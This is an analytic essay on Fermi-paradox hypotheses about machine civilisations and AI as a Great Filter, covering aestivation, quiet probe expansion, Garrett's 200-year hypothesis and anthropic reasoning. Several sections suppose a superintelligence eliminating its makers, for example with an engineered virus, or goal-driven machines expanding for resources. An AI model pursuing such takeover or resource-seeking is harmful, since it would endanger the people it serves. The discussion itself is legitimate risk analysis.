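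As the universe expands, the microwave background cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K, the lowest temperature the expansion allows. The formula above then gives about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits for the same energy as today. A computer can in principle avoid using this energy for any step it could run backwards, but it must still erase bits to correct errors, so even the best machines would benefit from the cold. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore collect its raw materials, shut down and wait for the universe to cool.

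Unlike city-states, these sleepers expand across a galaxy or further before they become quiet. Sandberg and colleagues predict that they would interfere with natural processes that waste the resources they are saving, and that we should be able to observe the interference.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization would gain nothing by waiting. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. The aestivation argument depends on that disorder going into the microwave background, where erasing a bit does take less energy at a lower temperature. But the universe today is full of matter that can absorb more disorder. For example, an engine running on the temperature difference between two objects can pump disorder into the cooler one until their temperatures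 are equal. The number of bits this erases depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky.

By this reasoning, waiting benefits a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. The objection is damaging because it means a civilisation would still have reason to expand, but no reason to sleep before it had finished. It doesn't apply in the same way to the migration hypothesis, since a civilisation can use a cold place as soon as it arrives.

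### Withdrawing and invading

In two Neocatastrophic hypotheses, Transcendence and Transcension, civilisations withdraw permanently. The futurist John Smart proposed Transcension, in which civilisations turn inward to ever denser and more efficient computing. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* describes the end of the process as leaving the physical universe. The hypotheses count as Neocatastrophic because a civilisation that had been growing more visible suddenly becomes undetectable.

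Transcension involves an inward turn much like the city-state's, and in the taxonomy they differ mainly in how fast it happens. Transcension also has the same weakness, since it explains the silence only if every civilization transcends. Broderick, who prefers it to the other hypotheses in the book, describes living and machine minds as converging on it "almost inevitably". If that were so, it would explain why there are no exceptions, but the claim of inevitability needs an argument.

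The Solipsist family includes a machine hypothesis called Bit-String Invaders. As the name suggests, the visitors would be made of information, and they might be here without our recognising them. Alexey Turchin examines a related danger in a paper on the catastrophic risks of SETI. Astronomers might receive a message containing a program for an AI that, when run, would turn the Earth into another transmitter. Turchin thinks most alien messages would probably be of this kind, because such messages multiply by being retransmitted. These transmissions would make the Galaxy noisier, however, so the idea solves the paradox only if the invaders also hide.

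### Would machines want to expand?

Natural selection acts on Turchin's messages even though they are not alive. This is a problem for *Against the Empire*, where the drive to expand is supposed to disappear along with biology. Selection needs only things that copy themselves with some variation and differ in how well they do it, and machines can do this. Even the Intelligence Principle, which Ćirković borrows from Dick, relies on competition between societies. If competition favors intelligence among machines, it may well favor expansion too.

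The main objection, however, doesn't depend on selection. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, whether a machine's goal is to gain knowledge, create happiness or make art. An agent could therefore choose to expand as a means to its goal, without any inherited drive to do so. Sandberg and colleagues adopt this view as a working assumption, writing that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". Ćirković is one of the three authors. Testing a hypothesis doesn't commit him to everything it assumes, but this premise is the most serious problem for his earlier argument.

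Ćirković returned to the earlier argument in a dispute with the philosopher Phil Torres, who had warned in 2018 that settling space would split humanity into many posthuman species in perpetual conflict with one another. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković asks what the "post" in "postbiological" means if the motives of biological humans persist. He regards the suppression of biological drives as the essence of postbiological evolution. He grants that different goals or ideologies could still cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to dominate has to show that they would.

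This conclusion follows partly from the definition of "postbiological". If the word means free of biological drives, we can't assume that every machine civilisation is postbiological. A mind copied from a living brain starts out with that brain's motives, and builders can give their machines ambitions like their own.

Elsewhere in the reply, Ćirković himself argues for expansion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. Ćirković thinks it naive to infer that all such goals would be equally common. He says a machine whose goal was to make spaceships would defeat the paperclip maker and be far more likely to fill the universe with its own values. Selection among machines would therefore favour those that spread. He also warns that if humans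 give up settling space, another species will take the resources.

The two positions are partly compatible. Ćirković distinguishes between settling the Solar System, the Galaxy and other galaxies, and a city-state does use its own planetary system. He also allows that expansion may stop being a good survival strategy in the postbiological era. But a spaceship maximiser has no reason to stop at the edge of its own system, and a single one would be enough to undermine this explanation for the silence.

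Ćirković (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, argues that in many scenarios machine civilisations would eventually merge back into the living universe, until nobody could tell the products of their culture from nature. They could then be large and still escape our notice. This explanation avoids the dispute about motives, but it attributes the silence to our seeing civilisations and mistaking them for nature, rather than to limits on their expansion. That makes it a Solipsist solution, close to New Cosmogony.

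### Expanding quietly

The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will increasingly leave their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would not settle the Galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that a rational AI would not build an empire but thinks it would still want backups of its civilisation. Once machines can run and extend a civilisation's industry in space with little help, the civilisation can protect itself against disaster by sending archives, genomes and equipment to other stars.

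Sending probes would take few resources. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. There are roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so one launch a year would cover them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

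Ivliev expresses the decision to send probes as pV > c, where p is the chance, over a billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on its survival, and c is the cost of the programme. Since c is tiny, almost any concern for the future justifies sending probes. But the inequality leaves out the risks the probes create. Copies that drifted from their makers' aims could become rivals, and over millions of years that is a serious possibility. Ivliev proposes limiting and auditing their replication. His argument also doesn't require every civilisation to accept it, because a single old one that did could seed a large region. This point counts equally against Popov, Transcension and the city-state.

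Such an expansion would be hard to see from a distance, since its small machines would use little power and seldom communicate. But Ivliev infers that no old civilisation with this kind of industry arose close enough to reach us, rather than that the probes are too quiet to notice. If one had, we would expect to find its probes in the Solar System. The obstacle must then come before a civilisation can build such industry.

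This inference conflicts with the rest of his argument, because the quieter the probes are, the less we can conclude from not having found any. Ivliev says that searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped, and he lists probes below our detection limits as another possibility. He prefers to explain the lack of probes by saying that nobody came, since this doesn't require many civilisations to be secretive or restrained. A careful search of the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small object could survive for millions of years would provide better evidence than our failure to notice one so far.

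## AI as a Great Filter, and what the silence says about existential risk

The machine civilisations discussed so far are quiet because they stay small or spread discreetly. AI could also silence the Galaxy by destroying the civilisations that build it. Two of the Neocatastrophic solutions in Ćirković's taxonomy cover this possibility.

In his 2009 review, Ćirković lists AI among the technologies whose misuse could end a civilisation, along with biotechnology, nanotechnology and geoengineering. His book calls this solution "Self-Destruction, Advanced Version". Like nuclear war, it breaks non-exclusivity because every civilisation has to destroy itself separately. Adding more dangerous technologies makes the solution a little stronger. If four technologies each destroy 90 percent of the civilisations that reach them, only one civilisation in 10,000 gets past all four, but that still leaves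 100 out of a million.

A defender could reply that AI is a better candidate than nuclear war. Whether a country starts a war depends on its politics, but controlling a machine much cleverer than its builders may be about equally hard everywhere. That shared difficulty would be the kind of mechanism for conformity that Brin asked for. The explanation would still have to cover civilisations that were unusually careful or never wanted such machines.

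In Deadly Probes, the other solution, self-replicating probes from a single civilisation can silence all the others. Either an early civilisation builds them as weapons, or a harmless probe miscopies itself and passes the fault on to its descendants. The probes might home in on radio signals, which give away a young civilisation, or sweep the Galaxy for targets. Because one release is enough, the hypothesis satisfies non-exclusivity, and Brin concluded in 1983 that it was one of only two hypotheses that did so while agreeing fully with observation. Ćirković notes that malfunctioning probes could leave some old civilisations untouched. Our own survival is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because we have been broadcasting for about a century. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, we can rule out listening probes only within about nine light-years.

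### Garrett's 200 years

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, raises the possibility that AI stops civilisations. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, adds a timescale, proposing that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

Garrett describes two dangers. Before AI surpasses its makers, rival groups will probably turn it into a weapon, and its speed could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Once AI surpasses its makers, a superintelligence might see little use in keeping living beings that need so much energy and space, and could eliminate them with an engineered virus. A species settled on several planets might survive either disaster. But AI is mainly a problem of computation, while space travel is limited by energy,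 materials and a hostile environment, so Garrett expects every civilization, including ours, to develop superintelligence before it settles other planets.

He then turns to the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R<sub>*</sub> · f<sub>p</sub> · n<sub>e</sub> · f<sub>l</sub> · f<sub>i</sub> · f<sub>t</sub> · L

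The first three terms of the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets and the number of suitable planets in each system. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, and Garrett uses an optimistic 0.1 for their product. That gives N ≈ 0.01 L, where N is the number of transmitting civilisations in the Galaxy and L is how long each keeps transmitting. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, which fits the failure of radio searches.

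The fit is weak evidence for a short L, because smaller biological terms would fit just as well. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the three fractions multiply to one in ten million, N is 0.1 even if civilisations last ten million years.

L is also an average, and a few long-lived civilisations can dominate it. If one in 1,000 lasted a billion years, the average would be at least a million years and N would be at least 10,000. Garrett's figures imply a new civilisation every century, or 40 million over four billion years. There would be an even chance that none escaped only if each had about a 1 in 58 million chance of escaping.

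This makes his practical advice puzzling. Garrett urges strict global regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on other planets. Both may be sensible, but if his hypothesis is right, a great many civilisations must have thought of them too and still failed. We could expect to do better only if we had reason to think we were very unusual. Settling other planets also helps only if the AI doesn't follow, and Garrett says machines would be especially well suited to space.

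### Would we see the AI?

An AI that killed its makers would outlast them and might expand. Hanson made this point in a parenthesis about what could destroy us before we spread: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) develops the remark. An AI that takes over its surroundings and keeps expanding has passed the Filter, whether or not the outcome is good. If AI regularly replaced civilisations like ours, we should see those AIs, or they should already have killed us.

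The more confident we are that the Filter lies ahead, the less likely it is that expanding AI is the main danger. If we are confident that expanding AI is the main danger, we should think that few civilisations ever reach our stage. The title of a 2014 post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, summarises the choice. Miller (2018) argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic than evidence for only one. At most one of the dangers can be real in his models, so some of the evidence for both must be misleading.

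The objection applies to half of Garrett's account. A nuclear war could destroy the machines too, but an engineered virus would leave them in charge of the planet. Garrett treats the absence of civilisations spanning star systems or galaxies as further support for a filter, but it supports one only if the filter stops the machines as well as their makers.

One possibility is that the machines cannot carry on without their makers. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes that intelligent species die out because contraception lets them have too few children. Machines take over more of the work as the population shrinks, but they never become conscious and remain tools, which stop when their owners are gone. However, a self-replicating probe would need only instructions and raw materials, not consciousness, and a species could have launched one before it died out. Dougan also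 infers from the lack of evidence of aliens that machines will not become conscious, but this follows only if there were other civilisations to build them.

Another reply is that the AI might have modest goals. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an earlier version of Lewis's argument, gives the example of a machine that only stimulates its own reward signal. Such a machine could stay at home indefinitely, though even it might seek more energy or protection from threats. Expansion could also be inconspicuous, since Deadly Probes would fill the Galaxy without building anything we could see from here. These replies show that silent destruction is possible, but they explain the whole silence only if almost every AI is quiet as well as deadly, which is a stronger requirement than Garrett's.

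Other commenters suggest that AI expands so fast that nobody sees it coming. If it starts d light-years away and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, its light arrives d(1/v − 1) years before it does. From 100,000 light-years away, that gives 900,000 years of warning at a tenth of the speed of light, but only 100 years at 99.9 percent. At speeds that high, young civilisations would nearly always see an empty sky. Another commenter replies that the Galaxy would fill up early, so most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen long before ours. The speed explains why we see no approaching machines, but not why they haven't already arrived.

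### The silence as a mirror

In 2009 Ćirković argued from Copernicanism that if other civilisations were silenced, we should expect to face the same risks, an inference he calls "mirroring". Planets older than the Earth show, on average, what lies ahead for planets like it. If their civilisations usually destroyed themselves, ours probably will too. If impacts or supervolcanoes killed them, such disasters must be more common than the Earth's history suggests, and we have been lucky. If they ended up under permanent totalitarian rule, we have little chance of avoiding it.

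The Great Filter argument explains why Hanson and Bostrom hope that we are alone. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) quotes Bostrom's remark about Mars: "It would be good news if we find Mars to be sterile." A dead Mars would be some evidence that life rarely begins, which would place the Filter in our past.

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, estimates the size of the Filter. We can see more than 10<sup>20</sup> stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the Filter must cut the odds by roughly twenty factors of ten. Even if only a tenth of those factors, or about two, lie ahead of us, our chance of ever expanding visibly is below 1 percent.

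Ćirković thinks we can hope that other civilisations exist without being pessimistic about our own future. On the phase-transition hypothesis, for example, other civilisations can be common even though the worst of the Filter, the era of frequent gamma-ray bursts, is behind us.

Ćirković had gone further a year earlier in *Against the Empire*, arguing that the absence of galactic empires is neither a good nor a bad sign for humanity, because the Filter removes only would-be empires, not city-states. He calls it a misconception that the prospect of finding life elsewhere should depress us, and sees no need for a "frantic search" for the Filter.

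He is right that failing to expand is different from dying. Hanson's description of the disaster includes losing our "ability or inclination" to use the resources we see, and losing the inclination might be pleasant. But the sky would look the same to us whether other civilizations were living quietly or had died out, so the distinction makes the silence neutral only if we already have good reason to expect quiet survivors. His case for them rests largely on the claim that machines will lose the drive to expand, which is doubtful.

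### A worked example

An invented example shows how much we can learn from the silence. Suppose there are only three possibilities, A, B and C, and we initially consider them equally likely. We multiply each probability by the chance of an empty sky if that possibility is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The last column adds a second piece of evidence, the hypothetical discovery on Mars of life that began independently of ours, which we assume is ten times more likely under B and C than under A.

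| Hypothesis | At first | Chance of silence | After the silence | After life on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intelligence is rare | 0.333 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.09 |
| B: it is common, and AI ends it silently | 0.333 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.90 |
| C: it is common, and AI ends it and expands visibly | 0.333 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The silence nearly eliminates C but does not change the odds between A and B, because it is certain under both. The discovery on Mars favours B over A, which is bad news because B gains most of the probability that A loses. The Martian life must have originated independently, because microbes carried between the planets by meteorites would show only that life had begun once. The factor of ten may also be too high, because Martian microbes would be little evidence of how often microbes lead to intelligent life.

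Under A, we can learn nothing from the silence about our own danger from AI, because nobody else in the neighbourhood has built one and so there are no failures to learn from. The sky would look the same whether the danger was 1 percent or 99 percent. We would have to estimate the danger by studying the machines and the people who build them. The post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* takes the empty sky as evidence against runaway AI, on the condition that there have been others like us, which A denies.

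Suppose the danger under A is 10 percent. Our overall chance of being destroyed by AI then falls from 70 percent before we look at the sky to 55 percent afterwards, because the silence nearly rules out C. This fall depends on which hypotheses we started with. Suppose we add a fourth, equally likely at first, in which civilisations are common, survive AI and expand visibly. The silence counts against that one too, and the overall danger rises slightly, from 53 to 55 percent.

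Suppose instead that the fourth hypothesis, D, is Ćirković's city-states, where civilisations are common, survive AI and stay quiet. D has the same starting probability as the others, and a chance of silence of 1. After the discovery on Mars, B and D each have a probability of 0.47. The discovery still makes it likely that other civilisations have existed, but whether we think they more likely died or went quiet depends on how plausible we found each hypothesis to begin with.

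### Three complications

The example gives A a third of the probability from the start, and this choice matters. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue for taking such a possibility seriously in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). People usually put a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, which hides how little we know. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, the uncertainty that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord suggest about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. As a much simpler example, suppose there is an even chance of 1,000 other civilisations or none. The average is 500, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone.

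They argue that an empty sky is not very surprising, and that pessimism about our survival based on it is "unfounded". The arithmetic supports this. Observing silence can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1 divided by the probability we gave silence beforehand. If A alone starts at 30 percent and guarantees silence, B can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most. This removes one argument for thinking AI dangerous but does not affect any others.

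Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) reaches a gloomier conclusion using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers like us. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the Filter comes late than if it comes early, so our existence favours a late one. If B and C contain a million times as many civilisations at our stage as A does, then given the silence, the probability of B is 99 percent, that of C is 1 percent, and that of A is about one in a million. According to *Katja Grace*, a short Lifeboat Foundation biography, she found in a longer work that two other principles for reasoning about observers also make the future part of the Filter larger.

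Even sympathetic readers disagree about this argument. *SIA won't doom you*, by someone who had once accepted it, concludes that it fails as presented because it ignores what we know about the age of the Galaxy and when we arrived. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* records the opposite change, from doubt to acceptance. SIA itself is also disputed. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) objects that it essentially rules out a small universe. And if advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA suggests that we are probably in one, in which case our empty sky need not be evidence about a late Filter.

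Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that our own past can also make existential risks look smaller than they are, because planets where a disaster killed everyone have no one left to record it. They call this the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a disaster strikes half of all inhabited planets in some period and leaves survivors on only a tenth of those it strikes. Out of 100 planets, 50 escape it and 5 survive it, so only 5 of the 55 planets that still have inhabitants, about 9 percent, have the disaster in their records. Historians on those 55 planets would estimate the risk at 9 percent, when it was actually 50 percent.

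Critics reply that survival is evidence. A planet has a 50 percent chance of being inhabited with a clean record if the disaster strikes half of all planets, and a 95 percent chance if it strikes only 5 percent. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk by nearly two to one, and this preference almost disappears only if we take our survival for granted. Ćirković seems to have given this reasoning some weight himself. In a 2009 footnote, he treats more than sixty years of survival with nuclear weapons as a vague argument against the idea that civilisations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* cites his work for the opposite caution, that having survived the Cold War gives us a biased view. Neither side can infer much about superintelligent AI, for which we have no long record of survival.
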